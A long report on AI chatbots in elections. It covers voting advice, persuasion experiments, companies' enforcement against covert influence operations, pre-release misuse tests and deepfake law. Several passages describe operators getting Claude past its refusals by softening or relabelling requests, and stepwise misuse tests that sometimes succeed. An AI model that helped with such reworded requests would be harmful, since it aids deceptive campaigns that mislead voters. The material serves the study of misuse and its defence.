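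Most importantly for elections, a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the same party whenever someone sends it a ballot. Grok 4's 96% score on Anthropic's test came out nine days after reports that Grok was recommending a straight Democratic ticket. The version on X may have differed from the one Anthropic tested, but both findings could also be true of the same model. To test whether its model favors one party on ballots, a company would have to send it many real ones, with and without the voter's views, and count the recommendations.

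It would also have to repeat the test during the campaign. Researchers at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July to November 2024, and collected more than 16 million answers. They found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Kulp, 2025).

### How often voters ask for advice

Almost all the public data on political use of chatbots concerns Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a study by the research newsletter Free Systems, used data that Anthropic released about conversations in April and May 2026. About half a percent of American conversations were mainly about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation.

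The study also found that elections increase this use. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it hardly changed in 22 states that voted later. The researchers estimated that a primary raised the share by about 20%. Eight states make a small sample, but they ran the same comparison for 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics.

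In October, Anthropic used a much broader definition in its own analysis and found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. In about 0.01%, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for, which is roughly one in every 50 conversations about elections. That is at most about 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, so the figure is rough.

On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics. Anthropic reported in December that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. This makes sense because many judicial candidates have no party label on the ballot, the press rarely covers them, and few voters know what they have done. Someone who has followed a Senate race for a year can ignore bad advice about it, but may know too little about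 two judges to question a chatbot's view of them.

The overall averages may understate the importance of advice, because a few thousand voters can decide a local race, and people are most ready to ask for a decision in those races. Claude's users also aren't typical voters, and their most common requests concern business and school work. The Free Systems figures don't cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

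Some people ask a chatbot for facts about the candidates, a match with their own views and a recommendation, all in one prompt. *Use AI This Election*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a prompt for the California primary in which the writer describes himself as a centrist liberal and names his favourite political writers. For each race, he asks Claude for the candidates' policies and endorsements, the main differences between them, and its advice.

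### How much a chatbot can change a voter's mind

Two large studies of chatbot persuasion came out in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a model instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, British participants discussed political issues with 19 models, some trained specifically to persuade.

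| Setting | Participants | Shift towards the side the model argued for |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points among the other side's voters |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points among the other side's voters |
| 707 political issues, UK | 76,977 | About 16 points on average for the most persuasive set-up, 26 among people who had disagreed |

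The American and British figures are points on a 100-point scale of support or agreement, not shares of the vote. A Trump voter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Even so, the American effect was around four times as large as the effect researchers had measured for television-style ads in 2016 and 2020. The Nature study also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the kind of contest in which Claude's users most often wanted advice.

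The models persuaded mainly by offering facts, or claims that sounded like facts. In the Nature study, the model became far less persuasive when it was barred from using facts. In the Science study, special training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better instructions by as much as 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate.

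An earlier paper, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages changed readers' attitudes, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban. Findings differ on whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Science study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message, and its much larger sample could detect smaller differences. A later comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that models could be more persuasive than human experts at persuasion.

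People's trust in a chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

All these experiments probably overstate what a hostile chatbot could do in a campaign, because researchers recruited people to sit through the conversation. Few Trump voters would choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for Harris. But a voter who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer and may not have made up her mind, so a model that leaned one way could influence her more than a paid participant.

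### What the experiments imply for each default

Even a chatbot that only states facts can change votes, since facts accounted for most of the persuasive effect. Its neutrality depends on which facts it selects, and it can't always find as much about both candidates. In Adam Johnson's conversation, ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration in detail but found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It said it had avoided assigning Anderson standard Democratic positions without evidence. That was better than guessing, but the voter still learned more about Capito.

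The small effect of tailoring is reassuring for chatbots that match voters with candidates, because knowing a voter's opinions doesn't seem to make a chatbot much better at talking her out of them. The greater danger is that the chatbot makes a mistake about the candidates, as with the left-leaning profiles in Japan.

None of the experiments tested a simple recommendation that a voter had asked for, so they don't show how many votes Grok's completed ballots might change. The better argument against recommending is that one chatbot can give the same advice to many voters. Suppose 20,000 people ask it about a judicial race and it gives them all the same name. If one in ten switches to that candidate from the other, the margin moves by 4,000 votes. Advice from friends and newspapers varies more, so its errors partly cancel out. A chatbot should therefore decline to choose for a voter who has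 given no criteria, as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini generally do. Asking what matters to her would be more useful than just refusing.

Defaults give little protection against deliberate persuasion, because the most persuasive models in the Science study were persuasive because of their training and instructions. A campaign that builds its own chatbot controls the instructions, and if it uses an open-weight model, it also controls the training. The experiments therefore give some support to OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots. Anthropic requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but participants in the December 2025 studies knew they were talking to AI and still changed their views. The experiments give much weaker support to OpenAI's ban on emails adapted to different groups of voters, because tailoring made little difference.

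## How the rules have been enforced

In a well-known case in January 2024, OpenAI enforced its ban on campaign chatbots by cutting off the maker of a bot that imitated a presidential candidate. Since then, most of the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have published involve people who hid their identities, which both companies prohibit. Judging by those cases, the two companies enforce much the same rule, even though their written rules differ on honest campaigning.

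### From a flagged conversation to a public report

Enforcement usually starts with software, because a company's staff can't read millions of conversations. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for signs of violations, and since June 2026 it has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

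Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a detector with those error rates looked only for election violations in a million conversations. At the 0.002% rate Anthropic reported in October, about 20 would contain one. The detector would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other conversations, or more than 600 false alarms for each violation caught. If a company closed accounts because of a flag alone, it would mostly punish innocent people. Ranking the flags by urgency lets reviewers start with the worst, but they may never get to a minor breach, such as one invented endorsement.

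Human investigators then try to find out whether several accounts belong together and who runs them. Anthropic's investigators found that about 70 seemingly independent news sites ran on the same deployment, and traced them to one Claude account. OpenAI's investigators noticed that an article on the website of a supposedly Israeli think tank called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that the article had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic language.

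The company then decides what to do about the account. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy has let it act when it suspects a violation, not just when it learns of one. Rijo pointed out that the revised policy also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use.

Investigators often have only suspicion, since they can see what a user asked for but not always whom the user works for. A warning also does less damage than a ban if the company is wrong. But Anthropic hasn't explained how strong the suspicion must be, and a campaign that loses its account for the last five days before a vote can't make up the lost time.

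After banning an account, a company may share web addresses, account names and other identifying details with competitors, social networks and the authorities. It may also publish the case, as OpenAI has done regularly since February 2024. Companies do not publish most enforcement actions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

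### Cases from the 2024 elections

On 19 January 2024, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a startup, because OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi had used OpenAI's models to build Dean.Bot for a super PAC that supported Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The bot talked to voters as if it were Phillips, but disclosed that it was an AI.

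The Washington Post had asked the super PAC about those rules the day before. According to the newspaper, the super PAC then asked Delphi to remove ChatGPT from the bot and rely on open-source models, and the bot ran that way until Delphi took it down. OpenAI acted quickly once the press was interested, but it could only withdraw its own model. It isn't publicly known how many voters talked to the bot.

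Two days before the same primary, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Pindrop, an audio security firm, compared the recording with the output of more than a hundred voice generators and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible within a week of the calls, but the primary was already over. ElevenLabs seems to have tightened its safeguards afterwards, because it blocked American politicians' voices in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that spring.

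In May 2024 OpenAI announced its first large group of bans for covert influence operations. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations had gained no significant audience from using OpenAI's services. One operation, run by the Israeli firm Stoic, wrote articles and comments and invented people to post them. Some of its material was about India's general election, then under way, and OpenAI reported stopping part of that activity within a day of its start. KQED reported that Meta banned Stoic from its platforms and sent it a cease and desist letter. OpenAI could see Stoic writing the comments, and Meta could see them appear on Facebook and Instagram. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that AI helped such operations write and translate more, but didn't solve their main problem of getting people to see the results.

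The best-known foreign case of that US election was an Iranian operation called Storm-2035. Microsoft described it in early August 2024. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to find the ChatGPT accounts involved and banned them about a week later. The operators had written short social media comments and articles for websites that posed as American news outlets, some liberal and some conservative. Most of the posts got few or no likes.

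OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far an influence operation has spread. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to Category Six. Ten months after the ban, the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed Storm-2035 again, under "Recidivist Influence Activity".

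OpenAI's most quoted figure from that year is that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the presidential election. Meta reported that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for images of the same five people that month. Neither number measures how many people wanted to deceive anyone. OpenAI's rule at the time covered any picture of a real person, so a request for Trump on a birthday card counted the same as one for Trump in handcuffs. A user who tried 40 wordings could also add 40 to the total.

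Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions against users worldwide in 2024, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators, according to its review of that year. The violations were mainly political campaigning. Anthropic's policy then prohibited promoting any candidate, so some of these users may have only wanted to produce honest campaign material, such as a leaflet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both narrowed the rules behind these counts in 2025. If either company had published the same count for 2026, the number would almost certainly have been lower, even if users had behaved the same way.

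### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of them and the Russian think tank operation from OpenAI's August report. All six relied on deceiving people about who was speaking, and the companies banned the accounts involved in each one.

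| Operation | Use of the model | Who found it | Time before the ban or report | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state-media staff, before Moldova's September 2025 election | Articles, including fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu | Anthropic | Ban at least two months after the vote | About 2,000 views for one matched Telegram post; state outlets carried other articles |
| Istanbul technology firm, Malaysia | Software to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Anthropic | Ban within four months of registering its fake news site | Category Two |
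| Marketer in Kenya, before the 2027 election | Batches of 50 tweets posing as ordinary citizens | Anthropic, after a tip from OpenAI | Not given | Category One |
| French advertising agency, six continents | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Ban at least four months after most of its fake commenting accounts appeared | Category Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | Fake news favouring the Awami League | Anthropic | Not given | Category Three |
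| Think tank promoted from Russia | Social media posts | OpenAI | Report 18 months after the website appeared | Low end of Category Three |

Anthropic's ban in the Moldovan case came too late to protect the election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then repeated the same story, which made it seem independently confirmed. Moldova voted on 28 September 2025, and Anthropic can't have banned the account before December, because its report covers only disruptions from that month on. The public learned of the case a year after the vote.

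In Malaysia, the operators used millions of voter records to target people in all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They sold the platform as a service, and one request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. Claude refused several requests, including one involving an invented dossier on an opposition politician, which it identified as defamation. The operators softened their wording and kept building. Anthropic doesn't specify which of its rules they broke, but the voter profiling probably violated its September 2025 ban on targeting, and the fake accounts violated its rules on deception. Anthropic has since dropped the targeting ban, so selling the voter profiles without the fake accounts might now be allowed.

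The Kenyan tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and described the opposition as falling apart. The same person used identical instructions to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. A request for 50 cheerful tweets gives a model little reason to refuse, and Anthropic found the account only because OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar move between companies, in which an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 involved an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. A ban at one company may send an operation to a competitor unless the two exchange information.

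Bans also do little to stop anyone willing to open new accounts. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 of them. The operator had written a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 picture descriptions from Claude at a time. Anthropic responded with a detector for that pattern of requests, which is harder for an operator to change than an email address.

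The latest operations OpenAI disclosed had more success with the public. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted two operations, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was a Russian-run research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. It mainly targeted Ukraine's reputation, but some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the operation Category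 Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted.

That rating applies to the whole operation, not to ChatGPT's contribution. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and the centre's employees seem to have done much of the published research themselves.

The other operation, which was Iranian, used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The first article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The operators' social media comments got very little attention, so persuading editors to publish articles evidently worked much better than posting comments from fake accounts.

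Companies assign these reach ratings themselves and don't seem to apply the scale the same way. OpenAI says Category Three involves some signs that content reached authentic audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels, though it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. A reader comparing the two companies' ratings might wrongly conclude that the Bangladeshi videos had as real an audience as the Russian think tank's Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

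None of Anthropic's nine cases concerned an American candidate's campaign, and neither did the cases OpenAI announced in June, August and October 2026, which involved operators in China, Russia and Iran. Yet 39 congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. OpenAI prohibits candidates from producing emails in bulk, while Anthropic allows it. This is the largest difference between the two companies' written rules, and the one with the least public evidence of enforcement. Perhaps the candidates all obeyed OpenAI's rule, or OpenAI warned some of them privately, or it didn't notice violations.

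### Anthropic's tests before release

Companies can also test a model's resistance to misuse before anyone misuses it. Anthropic published three such tests in April 2026. The simplest used the set of 600 requests, which pairs each harmful request with a legitimate one. Without the legitimate requests, a model could pass by refusing everything to do with elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is consistent with one mistake in 600.

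Influence operations rarely begin with an openly harmful request, so the second test used simulated conversations in which the user works towards the goal in steps. A user might ask for a description of a typical suburban voter, then for 12 such voters with names and jobs, and finally for a post from each complaining about the same candidate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Users can start again after a refusal, so a failure rate of 6% or 10% is high. Once a model is in use, Anthropic adds monitoring and standing instructions, which should stop some of the remaining attempts, but developers who build on Claude write their own instructions.

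The third test, which Anthropic ran for the first time before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, measured whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also ran the test without safeguards to see what the models could do. In that run, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign.

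These two models left tasks in the test incomplete mainly because they refused them, not because they lacked the skill. An equally capable open-weight model, retrained to stop refusing, could presumably complete about as many tasks as these two could without refusals. The April results are also somewhat dated, since Anthropic has released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.

A model can score highly in such tests and still help with operations like those in the September report. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to run a daily propaganda service through a local radio station. Claude refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. It also objected when the operator wanted to score employees partly on their politics, but accepted the same scoring system under neutral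 labels. It wrote contracts, scripts and job descriptions that would have looked ordinary in another setting. A test made up of recognisably harmful requests can't measure how often a model helps with ordinary-looking ones.

### How common the violations are

Anthropic's October analysis gives a rough idea of how rarely people break its election rules on Claude.ai. Its figure of 0.002% amounts to about five conversations in a sample of 250,000. With so few cases, chance alone could explain any result between about two and 12, so the true rate might well be twice as high. In December, Anthropic wrote that misuse had remained rare during the midterms.

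Rare violations can still produce a lot of deceptive material. One account at the French agency generated thousands of articles in about 20 languages. The Bangladeshi program called Claude through the API, and a survey of conversations in the consumer app doesn't count API use. A fake news campaign could therefore grow considerably without changing the 0.002% figure.

The number of published cases is no better as a measure of abuse. Suppose a company exposes ten operations in one election year and 20 in the next. If there were 100 operations each year, its detection rate rose from 10% to 20%. If the number of operations doubled from 100 to 200, the rate stayed at 10% and abuse got worse. Outsiders could tell these possibilities apart only with an independent estimate of the share of operations the company misses, for instance from researchers who run harmless imitation operations with its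 consent.

Companies certainly miss some misuse. Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, so counts from before June 2026 are probably too low. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations itself and learned of the other two through tips. One tip, from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian mercenaries, was about the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four, higher than any other it rated.

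Companies also choose which cases to publish, and their interests can affect the choice. In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had tried to influence American debates about technology. The first group posted comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the underlying debate legitimate. Still, OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. The accounts may have been as deceptive as OpenAI claims, but nobody outside the company knows whether it also found a covert operation in favour of data centres and chose not to publish it.

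### What each company discloses

| Company | Individual cases | Totals related to elections | Results of misuse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Regular reports since February 2024 | Refused candidate images, 2024 | Failure rates for its image generator |
| Anthropic | Threat reports since March 2025 | About 100 actions in 2024; share of conversations in violation, 2026 | Scores for harmful requests and simulated influence operations |
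| Google | Reports on how state-backed groups use Gemini | None known | None known for elections |
| Meta | Networks on Facebook and Instagram | Refused candidate images, 2024 | None known for elections |

OpenAI has the longest record of publishing cases about a chatbot, and its reports often describe an operation's websites and posts in enough detail for other researchers to check them. Anthropic's reports usually explain how the company found each operation and what Claude refused, and they list web addresses and accounts. Anthropic is also the only one of the four companies known to have published an estimate of how often users break its election rules.

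Google treats misuse as a security problem. In January 2025 its threat intelligence group reported that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the known use of Gemini by influence operators. That figure doesn't show how many accounts Google closed or whether any of the work was about an election. Meta's reports cover networks that post on its social platforms, whatever tools they used to write the posts, and contain little about Meta AI or Llama.

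xAI is the hardest to assess, because without a clear election policy, outsiders don't know what the company would count as a breach. The correction of Grok's ballot deadlines in 2024 changed the product after officials complained, and didn't involve action against a user.

Even OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less data than 24 civil-society organisations requested in June 2026. OpenAI's election statement describes the teams that investigate misuse but contains none of the requested figures. The most useful figure would be the number of accounts that OpenAI warned or closed for scaled campaign messaging in 2026. If it was zero, campaigns may have been free to ignore the ban. If it was several hundred, American campaigns faced a restriction on ChatGPT that they could avoid by switching to Claude.

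## What the law requires and what it leaves open

OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same US laws, so those laws can't explain why only OpenAI forbids campaigns from using its models to write emails in bulk. A good explanation should predict which companies differ, on which rule, and when a rule changes.

If state deepfake laws made OpenAI cautious about pictures of candidates, other companies that sell image generators in those states should have become cautious at about the same time, and OpenAI should not have relaxed its rule while the number of laws was growing. The explanation fails if either prediction is wrong.

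Law can more easily explain why one company behaves differently in Ohio and in Germany than why two companies behave differently in the same place. It also shows which matters legislators have left for companies to decide. Even within one country, a law can affect companies unequally because they sell different products.

### State deepfake laws and the people they cover

By July 2026, 31 US states had passed laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, but Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with one. The laws with a time limit usually apply in the 90 days before an election. Colorado requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool and give the time of creation.

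These laws mostly apply to whoever distributes the deepfake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints Minnesota's law, which covers "a person who disseminates a deep fake" or agrees to do so. The law applies only if the person knows, or has good reason to know, that the item is a deepfake, lacks the consent of the person shown, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the election result.

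Suppose a consultant uses an AI video generator to show a Minnesota candidate confessing to fraud, and a rival campaign posts the clip a month before the vote. The campaign has probably committed a crime, and so has the consultant if his contract covers distribution. The company that made the generator almost certainly hasn't, because it didn't post the clip or intend to influence the race. MultiState notes that many states also exempt news organisations and online platforms.

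Minnesota has written a law that targets toolmakers instead. Its 2026 ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures, carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. In July, xAI sued to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and the company appealed. A guest on MPR News (2026) called the law unusual for targeting the technology provider and thought it would be easier to defend than a law on political speech.

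Lawmakers also have a practical reason to aim election laws at distributors. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her campaign. Elon Musk and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, then shared it without the label. A federal appeals court found that Kohls's labelled video wasn't a deepfake under Minnesota's law, because no reasonable viewer would take it as fact, but that Franson's unlabelled post arguably was. Whoever made the voice generator couldn't have known which version people would see.

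### Why courts have blocked some of these laws

| Law | What it restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms had to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported | A judge struck it down in August 2025, and California appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Sharing materially deceptive election content | The same judge struck it down later that month |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Distributing materially deceptive election media | A judge struck it down in January 2026 |
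| Montana SB 25 | Election deepfakes | A judge blocked it in September 2026, but only for the people who sued |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Distributing election deepfakes | Still in effect in August 2026, with no ruling on whether it is constitutional |

Two legal objections have done the most to weaken state laws on AI in elections. The first is based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and makes it very hard for a state to restrict political speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling reason and that the restriction is no wider than necessary. The second is based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from civil liability for what their users post.

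A judge struck down AB 2655, California's anti-deepfake law, under Section 230, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The law applied to platforms, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Musk's company X was among those that challenged it.

AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against the people who shared the content, so it raised the free speech objection instead. The court's October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta* records that California defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez accepted election integrity as a compelling reason but found that California could have protected it with less restrictive means. He also objected to the requirement that satirists label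 their deepfakes, which he considered compelled speech. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the lawyers who represented Kohls, adds that the judge found the law too vague and that California couldn't tell him whether Kohls's own video broke it.

The Montana case involved much less sophisticated material. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates, altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge found that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but had written the law too broadly. The order protected only the committee and its treasurer, so the law still applied to everyone else in Montana seven weeks before the midterms.

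Minnesota's deepfake law has survived mostly for procedural reasons. In February 2026 the appeals court ruled that Kohls had no standing to sue, and that Franson had waited sixteen months too long to ask for an emergency order. X brought a separate challenge under Section 230. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had no standing for this part of its case either, because it hadn't shown that it distributes deepfakes to influence elections. The judge noted that X was "agnostic about a user's motivation", so the law hardly threatened it.

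None of these rulings settles whether Section 230 protects the maker of a chatbot. The law covers content that someone else provides, such as a video a user uploads to X. Grok generates its own answers and pictures, so xAI would have a weaker claim to protection than X has. If courts decide that AI companies are liable for what their models produce, they will all have a reason to be more careful with content about candidates. So far, every American AI company has faced the same risk, but their rules have differed.

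The First Amendment restrains governments, not businesses, which helps explain why company rules matter so much in the United States. A state that copied OpenAI's ban on honest bulk campaign emails or Midjourney's ban on campaign images would almost certainly lose in court, but the companies can impose those bans by contract. American law therefore lets companies adopt rules that no legislature could, but doesn't specify which ones.

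### Phone calls, a stalled bill and the fight over state laws

The clearest federal rule concerns phone calls. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 telephone law, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The commission later fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, and the phone company that carried them paid $1 million. The ruling did not impose any duty on voice-cloning companies such as ElevenLabs.

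Congress has not gone much further. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213) would bar people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again. Axios (2026) reported in August that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won power, which they did in November.

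OpenAI supports S. 1213, which would make campaigns and other distributors responsible for deceptive AI media, including fakes made with OpenAI's tools. It also supports S. 2346, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. Bernard noticed that neither bill seems to place any burden on the companies whose models make deceptive media. OpenAI therefore gives up very little by supporting them.

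OpenAI does support some legal duties for itself. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) calls for laws that require AI tools to include provenance signals in the images, audio and video they generate. OpenAI already marks its images, so such a law would mostly require competitors to do the same. OpenAI also favours disclosure in some political ads. It proposes no legal limit on bulk campaign messages, which suggests that it regards its own ban as a company choice and doesn't expect legislators to impose it on Anthropic.

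X has challenged in court the kind of law that OpenAI wants Congress to pass. The companies' positions on legislation match their own rules fairly well, since OpenAI has detailed election policies and xAI has no clear one. This is probably because each company's preferences shape both its rules and its position on legislation, not because the laws made the companies differ.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and 29 election deepfake laws were still in effect the following August, by Axios' count. Private plaintiffs, not the federal government, brought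 the cases in the table above. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the safety of the most advanced models, but its agenda includes no such request for election laws.

Even if Washington overrode the state election laws, AI companies would have little reason to change their policies, because those laws mostly bind their customers. Shapanka warned in September, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers also face risks from older rules written for other problems.

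One important American law, California's AI Transparency Act, does apply to toolmakers, though it isn't specifically about elections. Part of it took effect in August 2026. It requires companies with popular image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in their output and to offer the public a free tool for detecting the mark. It therefore avoids the question of whether a particular political message deceives people, on which AB 2839 failed.

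### European rules on marking, persuasion and advertising

The European Union regulates AI companies more directly. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that offer generative AI in the EU must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. People who use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial.

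Every company has the same duty to mark AI-generated content, but the work involved depends on what its products generate. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that Google has to mark text, pictures, audio and video, while Anthropic has no native audio or video generator to cover. Anthropic has signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Word choices in new Claude models follow a subtle pattern that a detector can recognise if the text is long enough.

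This could affect an honest campaign. If a volunteer writes a fundraising letter herself and asks Claude to correct the spelling, the corrected letter might carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this as a known limitation, along with the mark's tendency to disappear from short or heavily rewritten text. An opponent with a detector could truthfully say that the letter contained an AI mark, and voters might wrongly conclude that Claude wrote it.

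The AI Act also treats systems meant to influence an election or how people vote as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Tools that voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics, are exempt. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

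OpenAI draws a similar line when it allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for planning and administration but not for bulk messages to voters. Drawing this line may even help a company legally, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. The company can cite a ban on campaigning as evidence that it doesn't intend its chatbot to win votes. A vendor that builds a persuasion chatbot on someone else's model would probably have to meet the duties for high-risk systems itself.

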